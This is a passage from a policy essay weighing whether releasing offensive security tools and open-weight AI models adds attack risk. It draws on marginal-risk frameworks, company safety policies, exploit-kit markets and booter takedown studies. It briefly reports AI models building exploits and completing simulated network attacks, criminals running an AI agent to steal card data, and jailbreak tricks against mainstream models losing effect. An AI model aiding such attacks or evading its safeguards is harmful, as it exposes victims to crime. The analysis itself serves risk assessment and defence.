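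*Adding to the Dialogue* argues that society doesn't have to choose between restricting every tool and restricting none. Pharmacies sell some medicines over the counter and others only on prescription, and the author thinks security tools could work the same way. This is a fair answer to the claim that no line can be drawn, but it leaves open which tools should be restricted.

*Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering*, a defence of teaching the subject, quotes the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that requires countries to outlaw programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the offences it lists. This wording excludes textbooks and search engines. But it tests a program's purpose, not how easy the program is to use. A hard-to-use program written for thieves would be illegal, while Firesheep, which Butler wrote to shame websites into using encryption, would probably be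 legal.

Miessler suggested asking whether defenders can learn anything from a tool. Miessler leaned towards releasing more tools if they can, and was willing to discuss controls if they can't. This test would also leave most textbooks unrestricted, but the answer may be different for a bank than for a firm with no security staff.

Lewis and colleagues count information as high-risk only if it adds "a significant capacity to cause harm over what is already widely available", which leaves open what counts as significant. A critic could reply that a search engine saves honest people far more work than it saves criminals. That is a good reason to keep search engines, but a critic who gives it concedes that making attacks easier is not enough to condemn a release. The critic then has to estimate how many more attacks a tool will cause and how many it will help to prevent, and Bejtlich's article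 contains no such estimate.

Bejtlich accepted that offensive tools are hard to separate from defensive ones, and saw no point in asking researchers to keep their work private. The article's only request is that researchers publish ways to detect or block a new tool when they release it. This applies equally whether the tool saves an attacker five minutes or a year.

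## The case for measuring marginal risk, and the choice of baseline

A third view holds that someone has to estimate how much risk each release adds, because it is not enough to know that an attack was already public or that a release makes it easier.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors break the task into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
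2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper is about open-weight models, but its steps would work just as well for an exploit kit. The step of describing existing defences is easy to skip, but it can change the estimate of added risk. Email filters catch some phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, so a model that writes such messages may add less risk than its output suggests.

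### One case through the six steps

Kapoor and colleagues used the example of software that automatically searches other software for flaws. The possible attackers ranged from lone hackers to states, and many already had automated tools such as Metasploit. Attackers also had a built-in advantage, because they needed only one usable flaw while defenders had to worry about all of them. Defenders could run the same kinds of tools on their own systems, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw did not expose everything.

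The paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded in finding security flaws with open models. Criminals advertised services for finding flaws on the dark web, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. Closed models were not obviously safer, because searching for flaws is a normal part of security work and a company monitoring its users would struggle to tell security testers from criminals.

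The paper suggested that defenders could adapt fairly easily by using the same models. It concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

This was a reasonable judgement in February 2024, but it rested largely on an absence of evidence. By autumn 2026 some of it was out of date, since GLM-5.3 had built working browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. The assumption about access had held up better, since selected defenders had Mythos Preview for several months before a comparable open model appeared. The paper states its assumptions, so later readers can check each one, which they could not do if it had only concluded that the risk was low.

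The method does not always support release. The same analysis found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images altered to show real people.

They also examined seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven, on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biology, had no evidence of what open models would add. Kapoor and colleagues said that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. The same gap is also a problem for defenders of open release, because a study that did not measure marginal risk cannot show that it is small.

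Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model, because the six steps include no way to weigh the risk against the benefits and cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### The US government's version

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, adopted the idea in a report on open-weight models in July 2024. In its chapter on method, NTIA's *Background*, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

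- It is greater than the risk from similar models whose weights are not public.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that developers have already released.

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that, on its own, would lead to 1,000 extra attacks a year, and that an attacker who has one model gains nothing from the other. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds no attacks, given that the other model will be out anyway, yet together the releases add 1,000. NTIA warned that it is not "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" merely because equally unsafe systems exist and the marginal risk is therefore low.

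The agency also admitted that the conditions were hard to test. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, and they can infer little about the next model from their results. The evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when nobody can take the weights back.

NTIA's *Public Safety* called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear. It noted that free tools such as Metasploit already existed, and that attack tools had been getting easier for poorly resourced attackers to obtain for years, so AI models might just continue the trend. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the trend is made up of individual releases, each of which presumably looked like a continuation of the earlier ones.

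Overall, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them. Most organisations that commented had supported a marginal-risk analysis. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, wanted the agency to compare them with both older technology and closed models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, concerned about misuse in biology, also thought the comparison with older technology was important. But agreement on what to measure did not settle who should bear the burden of proof. GitHub argued that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, which is a strong argument if the regulator bears that burden. If the developer bears it, the same lack of evidence would count against release.

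### Looking for the expensive steps

One way to get better evidence is to measure how AI changes the time, money and skill an attack requires. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argued that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled could become much quicker, cheaper or easier. They adapted their approach from inflation statistics. Just as statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, the team proposed tracking the resources needed for a basket of typical attacks.

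To choose the test problems, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and settled on seven kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. To find the bottleneck steps in each, they used detailed records of past break-ins and asked experts to estimate what each phase had cost the attackers. They then selected 50 problems that required the skills needed at those bottlenecks. They aimed to combine the results into a "cost differential score", which would be higher the more a model could cut attackers' costs.

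Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 11 of the 50 problems and only one of the 12 hardest. That result is now out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

The pattern in the old results is still useful. Gemini succeeded least often at exploiting flaws (about 6%) and most often at avoiding detection and attribution (40%). Evaluators at the time paid much more attention to exploiting flaws. If a gang's main difficulty was staying hidden, a test of exploit-writing would have suggested that the model was of little use to the gang.

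The time an AI model saves depends on how long its answers take to check, as well as how often they are right. Suppose a step takes an expert ten hours, and a model gets it right 40% of the time. If checking the answer takes one hour, the expert spends that hour every time and does the full ten hours' work in the 60% of cases where the model is wrong. The average is seven hours, a saving of 30%. If checking takes four hours, the average is ten hours, and the model saves no time despite having the same success rate.

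The comparison with inflation also has a weakness. If a basket contains two equally weighted attacks and AI halves the cost of one, the price of the basket falls by a quarter. But criminals can switch entirely to the cheaper attack, in which case their costs fall by half. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to keep updating the basket, which would help, but an update can only record a switch after criminals have made it.

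### From costs to dollars of harm

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm itself. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, using the same four factors as the earlier accounting, including the number of attackers and the harm per success.

Their worked example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which malware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. They estimated that, without useful help from AI, ten criminal groups would each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% would succeed, and that each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated the income this would imply for each gang member and found it plausible.

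The team next had to estimate how AI would change each number. Nobody could observe this directly, so the team asked experts to infer it from test problems. The experts estimated how many groups there would be, and how often they would attack, if an AI model could solve a given problem. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, each with a range, then discuss the results with the others and revise them. This took so much work that the team did it for only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

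In seven of the nine cases, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated harm, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and no single factor explained all the increases.

The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with less room for very large losses. This alone lowered the averages, so the falls are partly a product of the method.

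The ransomware case allows a comparison of the two kinds of expert. They mostly agreed on the chance that an attacker would get through a particular step, but disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimates implied far larger increases in total harm, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight cases may be much too low. But only nine human experts took part, all volunteers, and they also disagreed widely with each other about quantities.

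The ranges are wide even for the simulated experts, who disagreed less. With the AI of late 2025, their 90% ranges were about 4 to 58 ransomware groups and 71 to 588 attacks per group. Total annual harm ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, so the top of the range is almost 200 times the bottom. The most likely figure was $103 million, compared with $102 million without AI, but the team calculated the two figures differently, so their similarity does not mean that AI added no harm.

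Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They hoped that publishing the numbers would let experts see exactly where they disagreed, and it does. For example, two people who argue about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" may find that they agree about the chance of success and differ only about how many new gangs will form.

Such models are also hard to use for judging a release, because they compare a world in which attackers make full use of AI with one in which AI gives them no real help. The marginal risk of one new AI model is the difference between two worlds that both have AI, and that difference could easily be too small to detect within a range as wide as $9 million to $1.7 billion.

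Waiting for the totals to change would not work much better. Anterola and colleagues, who drew on these risk models, put the world's losses from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that a model like Mythos Preview would cause less than $1 billion of extra harm a year only if attackers' access were cut to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. That implies roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year with public access. Many of the inputs were their own illustrative choices, so the figure is very uncertain. Even an increase of that size would be hard to detect in a total that is uncertain by several hundred billion dollars.

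### The moving baseline

Even with better measurement, evaluators would still have to choose what to compare a release with, because different baselines give different but correct figures. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks a year before generative AI and there are 2,000 now, and that a new open-weight model would raise the number to 2,200. Attacks would be up 120% from before generative AI and 10% from today. If the developer would otherwise have offered the model only through its own servers, and this would have led to 2,150 attacks, publishing the weights adds just over 2%.

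Today's level of risk seems the natural baseline for judging a single release, since nobody can undo the earlier ones. The main objection is that this baseline already includes the risk those releases added. Suppose an industry accepts any release that raises the number of attacks by no more than 10% over the level just before it. Ten successive releases that each add 10% would all pass, and together they would raise attacks by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, from 1,000 a year to almost 2,600, without anyone having to decide whether the total increase was acceptable.

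This calculation assumes that defenders do nothing between releases. If better defences cut attacks by 10% after each release, every round multiplies the number of attacks by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and after ten rounds there are about 904, fewer than at the start. A moving baseline is therefore dangerous only when defences fail to keep up. Kapoor and colleagues included the ease of defence because they wanted analysts to ask whether defences will keep up. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

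A fixed baseline would detect the accumulated increase. With a limit of 20% above the original 1,000 attacks, the first release would pass and the second would fail, because two successive increases of 10% compound to 21%. But if all ten releases had happened anyway, an eleventh that added no attacks would also fail, because attacks would already be far above the limit, and its developer could fairly object to being blamed for the other ten.

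One compromise is a shared allowance. An industry could decide, for example, that releases may together raise the risk by at most 50%, and count each release's own increase toward that limit. Four releases that each raise the risk by 10% would fit, because their increases compound to about 46%, but a fifth would exceed the limit. This caps the total without holding a developer responsible for somebody else's model. But it would favor whoever released first, and somebody would need the authority to track the total and refuse the fifth release.

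Companies' own rules differ on the baseline. According to Anterola and colleagues, the September 2025 version of Google's framework sets its threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities by comparing a model with a world "without generative AI". OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do and doesn't specify a baseline.

### When a rival has already released one

The choice of baseline matters in practice when a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements", but said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

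The announcement accompanied a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach, and in July Anterola and colleagues still treated the April 2025 version as current.

Fortune (2025) reported that the passage about rivals had drawn criticism, but there is a reasonable case for it. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model mainly inconvenience honest users, such as security testers whose requests the model refuses. This is the "already available" argument with a rival's model in place of a published method, and it has the same weak point. It works only if the rival's model is about as capable, cheap and easy to use for the attack in question.

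The conditions limit the damage less than they appear to. Whether an adjustment increases "overall risk" depends on the baseline, and almost any adjustment will appear to add little risk if the baseline already includes the rival's model. The promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum, but that minimum can fall, because the least careful company in effect sets it for the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 55% and keep its promise. If another company then released a model whose safeguards stopped 30%, OpenAI could go down to 35%.

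Anterola and colleagues quote a more general statement from Google's framework, that the measures will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A company could later cite this statement as a reason to relax the measures, although the statement does not announce any intention to do so.

Anthropic has described safety as "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The policy also requires regular risk reports. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explained that these are meant to be candid even when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms but adds little to the overall risk, "because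 you should see the other guy". Publishing both the total risk and each model's addition to it is a sensible answer to the moving baseline, because readers who see only a series of small additions may miss how much the total has grown. But publishing the total does not oblige anyone to act on it.

In its response, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI expressed concern that other companies would use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it still preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. This seems right as far as it goes, because a company that openly says it will respond to its rivals is at least easier to hold to its conditions than one that does so quietly.

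Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that does not depend on what rivals do. Stronger safeguards would become necessary once a model could complete the simulated 32-step network attack from start to finish, with a fixed budget and a set number of trials. Companies could be stricter, but none could cite a competitor as a reason to fall below the minimum. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no existing body could enforce this across companies.

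The proposal also gives up on measuring the risk a model adds, which was Kapoor and colleagues' aim. A model would need the extra safeguards even if every criminal already had an equally capable one, in which case the safeguards might prevent very few attacks. Supporters could answer that some wasted effort is acceptable for a rule that cannot weaken a little with each release. The strength of that answer depends on how many attackers have an equivalent model and how much the safeguards burden honest users.

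## Does a cheaper attack mean more attacks? Exploit kits and attacks for hire

Bejtlich's complaint that free tools save intruders money matters only if the savings lead to more attacks. For criminals who attack for profit, simple economics gives a reason to expect this. An attack is worth attempting only if

chance of success × value of the victim > cost of the attempt

where the value of the victim means what the attacker can get out of them. At a success rate of 1%, an attack that costs $100 needs victims worth more than $10,000. If the cost falls to $1, victims worth just over $100 are enough.

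Suppose a country has 1,000 firms worth $20,000 each to an attacker and a million households worth $300 each, and 1% of attempts succeed. At $100 an attempt, attacking a household brings in $3 on average, for a loss of $97, so only the firms are worth attacking. At $1 an attempt, attacking a household makes an average profit of $2. If attackers try every profitable target once, a hundredfold fall in cost raises the number of successful attacks about a thousandfold, from 10 to 10,010.

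If the households had been worth only $50 each, the same fall in cost would not have made any of them worth attacking. The effect of a fall in cost depends on how many potential victims lie between the old threshold and the new one, which can't be worked out from the size of the saving alone.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to explain why close to two billion people could neglect basic security online while only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. He distinguished scalable attacks, such as spam, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some work on each victim. Targeted attacks therefore reach far fewer people, and the attacker has to pick victims who are worth more than average.

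Finding those victims can cost more than they are worth. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the name of the customer's dog. This would occasionally get an attacker into an account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to pay off when only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a mammogram, which doctors have had decades to improve, is about 14.5 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it.

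Then the attacker has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords rely on "money mules", people who receive a transfer and send it on in a form that the bank cannot reverse. According to Herley, a mule can be used for only one or two transfers. A gang with ten mules can empty at most 20 accounts, whether it has stolen 100 passwords or 100,000. Free software for stealing passwords would help this gang little, because the number of mules it can recruit limits how many accounts it can empty.

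Herley called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", reasoning that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everybody all the time. This seems right for crime committed for money, though it has little bearing on people who attack out of spite or for a government. Cost could also restrain criminals less if software comes to do other steps of the attack, such as choosing victims and moving money.

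Attackers can gain far more access than they use, as the October 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber shows. *Uber Paid Hackers $100K to Conceal 2016 Data Breach* (Sheridan, 2017) reports that the hackers obtained data on 57 million people and that Uber paid them $100,000 to keep quiet. According to *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026), two criminals had hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked login details and found more than 100,000 that still worked. They ranked the companies these logins belonged to by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came first. They used only one other set of credentials before the police arrested them.

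Sanabria concludes that there are too many easy targets and not enough attackers. But the two men may have picked the most valuable targets, and most of the rest may not have been worth an afternoon's work. Software that does the follow-up work could put the other companies in danger if the attackers were short of time, but it would change little if those companies had nothing worth stealing.

Some recent figures favour Sanabria's view. Sanabria reports research by the consultancy NorForge on criminals who used an AI agent called Cairn, giving it instructions as crude as "fetch credit cards". About nine in ten attacks failed, but each target cost only $4.17, or roughly $50 per success. At that price even a small shop could be worth attacking, if the criminal can sell what the agent finds.

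### What the customer of an exploit kit paid for

Exploit kits lowered the cost of attacking ordinary people's computers long before AI agents did. *Quantitative assessment of risk reduction with cybercrime black market monitoring* (Allodi, Shim and Massacci, 2013) described a kit as essentially a website. When a browser connected, the kit checked the computer for flaws, used a matching exploit and installed whatever malware the kit's customer had chosen.

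To find out what exploits cost on a Russian cybercrime market, Luca Allodi spent about six months building a false identity that would get past its administrators. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) analyses the market's advertisements from July 2010 to April 2017 and identifies 89 exploits in 38 packages. Six of the packages were exploit kits, which sellers rented out for between a week and a month at a time. During the rental, the sellers added new exploits and disguised the old ones so that antivirus programs would not recognise them.

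The median kit cost $400 and contained seven exploits. Most of the other packages were exploits sold on their own, at a median price of $3,000, and the buyer still had to work out how to deliver them to victims. Kit prices fell over the period. The sample included only six kits, so these figures are rough, but the price gap is large.

Herley's figures give an idea of what the difference meant to a small-time criminal. Criminals could sell access to infected computers in rich countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand. At those prices a customer who rented a kit for $400 had to infect between about 2,200 and 4,000 computers to cover the rent. Someone who bought a single exploit for $3,000 had to infect between about 17,000 and 30,000. (Both would have had other expenses, and both could have earned more by robbing the computers' owners directly.)

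Most of the exploits in the kits attacked old flaws. When an exploit first appeared on the market in a kit, the flaw it attacked had typically been public for 294 days. The market had a rule against selling public material, and its administrators stopped one vendor from charging $3,000 for a Windows proof of concept on the grounds that the code was public, "if not today, tomorrow". Yet customers in the same market paid hundreds of dollars for a few weeks' use of exploits for flaws that had been public for months. The "already available" argument does not easily explain these payments. The customers were evidently paying for the packaging and upkeep.

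### Did the kits lead to more attacks?

Criminals attacked most of the flaws that the kits covered. *A Preliminary Analysis of Vulnerability Scores for Attacks in Wild* (Allodi and Massacci, 2012) checked 103 flaws that kits exploited against the security company Symantec's records of real attacks. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of them, compared with 4% of flaws that had published exploit code but were not in a kit, and 2% of the remaining flaws in the US government's database of almost 50,000.

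The gap between 76% and 4% doesn't measure the effect of the kits. Kit developers had good reason to choose flaws that were easy to exploit and present on millions of computers, and criminals might have attacked many of those flaws anyway. The records also came from a company that mainly protected home computers, which the kits' customers targeted.

Allodi, Shim and Massacci also counted attacks, using about 90 million that Symantec's sensors recorded between October 2009 and November 2012. Kits covered about 20% of the flaws under attack, but those flaws drew up to 40% of the attacks. At the peak, they drew about 2.7 times as many attacks on average as the other flaws under attack. The peak came in September 2011, when a major new version of Blackhole, a very popular kit, came out. The researchers only speculated that the two were connected. Their data showed which flaw an attacker had used,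 but not whether the attacker had used a kit.

In the 2017 study, Allodi looked at price directly, using the 78 exploits that had been on the market for at least a year. Symantec had seen 66 of them used on a large scale. Exploits in more expensive packages were less likely to be among the 66, even after allowing for the severity of the flaw and the amount of discussion the package attracted. The estimate implies that doubling the price of a package roughly halves the odds of large-scale use, which would lower the overall rate from 85% to about 73%.

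This is the most direct evidence that cheaper attacks are more common, but it is fairly weak. It rests on 12 exploits that Symantec did not see, and the reduction in the odds could plausibly be anything from a tenth to almost three-quarters. Allodi called the result a correlation. A vendor might charge more for an exploit sold only to a few discreet buyers, who choose their targets, so Symantec would be less likely to notice it. Kits were also the cheapest packages and the easiest to use, so part of the apparent effect of price may be due to convenience.

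### Taking the service away

Police takedowns of criminal services are a better test, because they remove the packaged attack but leave the public knowledge about it in place. If that knowledge was all that customers needed, attacks should continue much as before.

Two possible cases are the exploit kits Blackhole and Angler. Russian police arrested the developer of Blackhole in October 2013, and Angler, another leading kit, vanished in June 2016 after further arrests in Russia. But Allodi found that exploits for Java, a frequent target of the kits, became much rarer on the market after 2013, and noted that Java's default settings had become stricter that January and that browsers had begun to block such add-ons. Any drop in attacks after Blackhole closed could therefore be due to the arrest, the stricter settings or both. The trade also continued after Blackhole, with a kit called RIG offering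 an exploit for a 2016 flaw on the same market.

Booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, are easier to study. These attacks flood a website or somebody's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20. Many of the victims seem to have been people playing online games, and attacks rose in the school holidays. Most customers were probably not looking for a profit, so Herley's calculation does not apply to them directly, but cost or inconvenience could still put them off.

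In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what happened to the number of booter attacks when the police intervened. They counted attacks per week from 2014 onwards, using decoy computers that booters unwittingly enlisted in their attacks. They modelled the counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and the time of year, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction. They found five, each beginning around the time of a police action or a related event.

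| Event | What customers lost | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | The main place to find a booter | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | Nothing | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | One large booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai malware, and arrests (October 2018) | No major booter | 40% | 8 weeks |
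| FBI operation (December 2018) | Seven booters | 32% | 10 weeks |

The FBI operation cut attacks by 32% for ten weeks, although people still knew how to carry out denial-of-service attacks and dozens of booters were still running. Evidently, many customers were unable or unwilling to carry out attacks themselves. But the fall prevented only about as many attacks as would normally take place in three weeks, or some 6% of a year's total. One of the booters that the FBI had closed returned in March under a similar name, and attacks began to grow again.

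Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter return quickly at a new address. Collier and colleagues, who found a larger fall, thought the results differed because the Kopp study covered only a few months and did not adjust for the usual rise in attacks around Christmas.

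Later operations achieved less. After an international takedown in December 2022, attacks fell by 20% to 40% and recovered in about six weeks, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The full study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), reports a smaller drop on the booters' own counters, from about 55 million attacks a week to 45 million. A second wave of takedowns in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect.

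These recoveries lend some support to the "already available" argument. The source code of many booters had leaked, so a new operator did not have to start from nothing. Only a few people had to understand the public material well enough to restore the service for everybody else. The material therefore limited what the police could achieve by closing websites, even though most customers could make little use of it themselves.

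### Inconvenience or fear?

This reading does not easily explain every fall in the table. Attacks also fell after two people were sentenced, although customers had lost no service they were using, and one of those falls was the largest of all. A takedown makes attacks less convenient, but it also reminds customers that they are committing a crime, so some may have stopped out of fear.

An advertising campaign by the UK's National Crime Agency suggests that fear or second thoughts can be enough to stop attacks from increasing, even when no booters are closed. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency paid for Google adverts that warned British users searching for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing throughout 2017, but they stopped growing while the adverts ran. Attacks on American targets kept rising during that time, and faster than before.

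There is some evidence that inconvenience also deters attackers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, customers of the booter vDOS could still pay in Bitcoin, but an earlier study cited by Collier and colleagues found that only 11% of those who had paid by PayPal switched. The service, price and legal risk were much the same, and the only new obstacle was learning to use Bitcoin. Some of the other 89% may have gone to a different booter, so the figure may overstate how many gave up. It still suggests that a fairly minor nuisance can put off many casual attackers.

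The method used to find the five periods is also somewhat suspect, because Collier and colleagues looked for dips first and matched them to events afterwards. With about a dozen police actions and court cases in under three years, a random dip would often have fallen near one of them. They had better evidence than the timing, however. The booters' own attack counters, which they collected separately, dropped at the same times. The effects also differed between countries in ways that make sense. The FBI operation had no detectable effect on attacks in France, which had a large French-language booter market of its own. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after the Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, presumably in revenge.

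### The release of Mirai

By contrast, the attack tool Mirai became public overnight. This malware took over poorly secured devices, such as internet-connected cameras, and used them together as a botnet for denial-of-service attacks. In September 2016 it hit the journalist Brian Krebs's website with what was reported as the largest such attack on record. On 30 September its author posted the source code on HackForums, apparently fearing arrest and wanting an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix.

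Mirai had already broken the record while its code was private, so the fact that the attack on Dyn came after the release does little to show that the release caused it. A better measure of the release's effect would be how many separate groups were running Mirai botnets before and after it.

The weekly counts by Collier and colleagues can't show whether publishing Mirai's code led to more attacks. They cover attacks that bounced traffic off other people's computers, whereas a botnet like Mirai sends its traffic straight to the victim. HackForums also closed its booter section four weeks after the code appeared, so the measured attacks fell by 30% just as other people were getting hold of Mirai. That drop could be mistaken for an effect of publishing the code.

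Even a large increase in the number of operators would not have increased attacks proportionally, because they were all competing for the same insecure devices. As a hypothetical example, if there were 500,000 such devices and each could serve one operator at a time, one operator could control all of them, but 50 operators would have an average of 10,000 each. The release might then lead to more frequent but smaller attacks. That would increase the risk to people with home connections, though it might reduce the risk to a company the size of Dyn.

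### Have ordinary criminals taken up AI?

Two of the researchers who counted booter attacks have since looked for signs that AI is making cybercrime cheaper in the same way. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that touched on AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. They later added data up to 10 July 2026.

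They found much talk about AI but little change in the technical side of crime. Skilled programmers used AI to save time on routine code, while beginners got little out of it and mostly preferred ready-made scripts. Chatbots advertised as built for crime attracted many requests for free access but very few accounts of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Safeguards on the mainstream models seemed to help. By late 2024, forum users complained that tricks for getting round them stopped working within days.

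Hughes and colleagues explain this finding by arguing that a lack of technical skill had stopped holding criminals back years earlier. Criminals could already rent or copy most of what they needed, so a tool that wrote code helped them little. This explanation fits the history of exploit kits and booters well. It also means the finding does not carry over to attacks that nobody has packaged yet, where skill may still be scarce.

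AI made more difference in businesses that depended on volume, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even there, lower costs did not make it easy to profit. Forum users who earned advertising revenue from junk websites complained that it was falling. They blamed chatbots, which many people now used instead of Google, and the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. They responded by using AI to produce more pages. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to AI companions.

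In the break-even sum at the start of this section, the value of a victim is fixed, but these complaints suggest it can fall. It can also fall when costs fall for every attacker. If 100 scammers share takings of $1 million, they make $10,000 each. If cheap tools bring in another 900 scammers and the takings stay the same, they make $1,000 each. The public receives far more scam messages but loses no more money in total.

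From January 2026, forum users began to adopt Anthropic's Claude in large numbers, mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Users commonly posted that they had finished a project with AI but could not find a way to make money from it, much as Herley would have predicted.

The study covered only forums open to anyone, not private groups, and a criminal with a profitable new method has little reason to post about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would by now have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier ones did. This is persuasive for anything that works like a booter, because somebody has to advertise it, but less so for a free program that criminals can download and run without buying anything from each other. ARTEX, a program of this kind, came out 16 days after their data ended,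 and GLM-5.3 followed in August.

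## Does published exploit code bring more exploitation? Evidence from vulnerability disclosure

Customers of exploit kits paid for packaging and upkeep, whereas published exploit code is free to anyone who can make it work. If cost and inconvenience hold attackers back, publishing the code should bring more attacks. Researchers have looked for this effect since the early 2000s, mostly by tracking how attacks on a flaw change after it becomes public.

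The person who finds a flaw largely determines how it becomes public. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and both publish on an agreed date. Their agreement to keep the flaw secret until then is called an embargo. Embargoes can fail, as one did for the PHP flaw in October 2026. In full disclosure, the finder publishes immediately, whether or not a fix exists.

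Most exploit code is published after the vendor has patched the flaw. Unit 42's *state of exploit development*, a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 published exploits to catalogued flaws. Only 14% had appeared before the patch, and on average an exploit appeared 37 days after it. Most published code is therefore useful mainly against people who have not installed an available patch.

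### Why a simple comparison misleads

In Allodi and Massacci's figures, excluding the flaws in kits, flaws with published exploit code were about twice as likely to have been attacked as those without it. But the flaws that attract criminals also attract researchers, so this difference doesn't show that publishing code doubles the chance of an attack.

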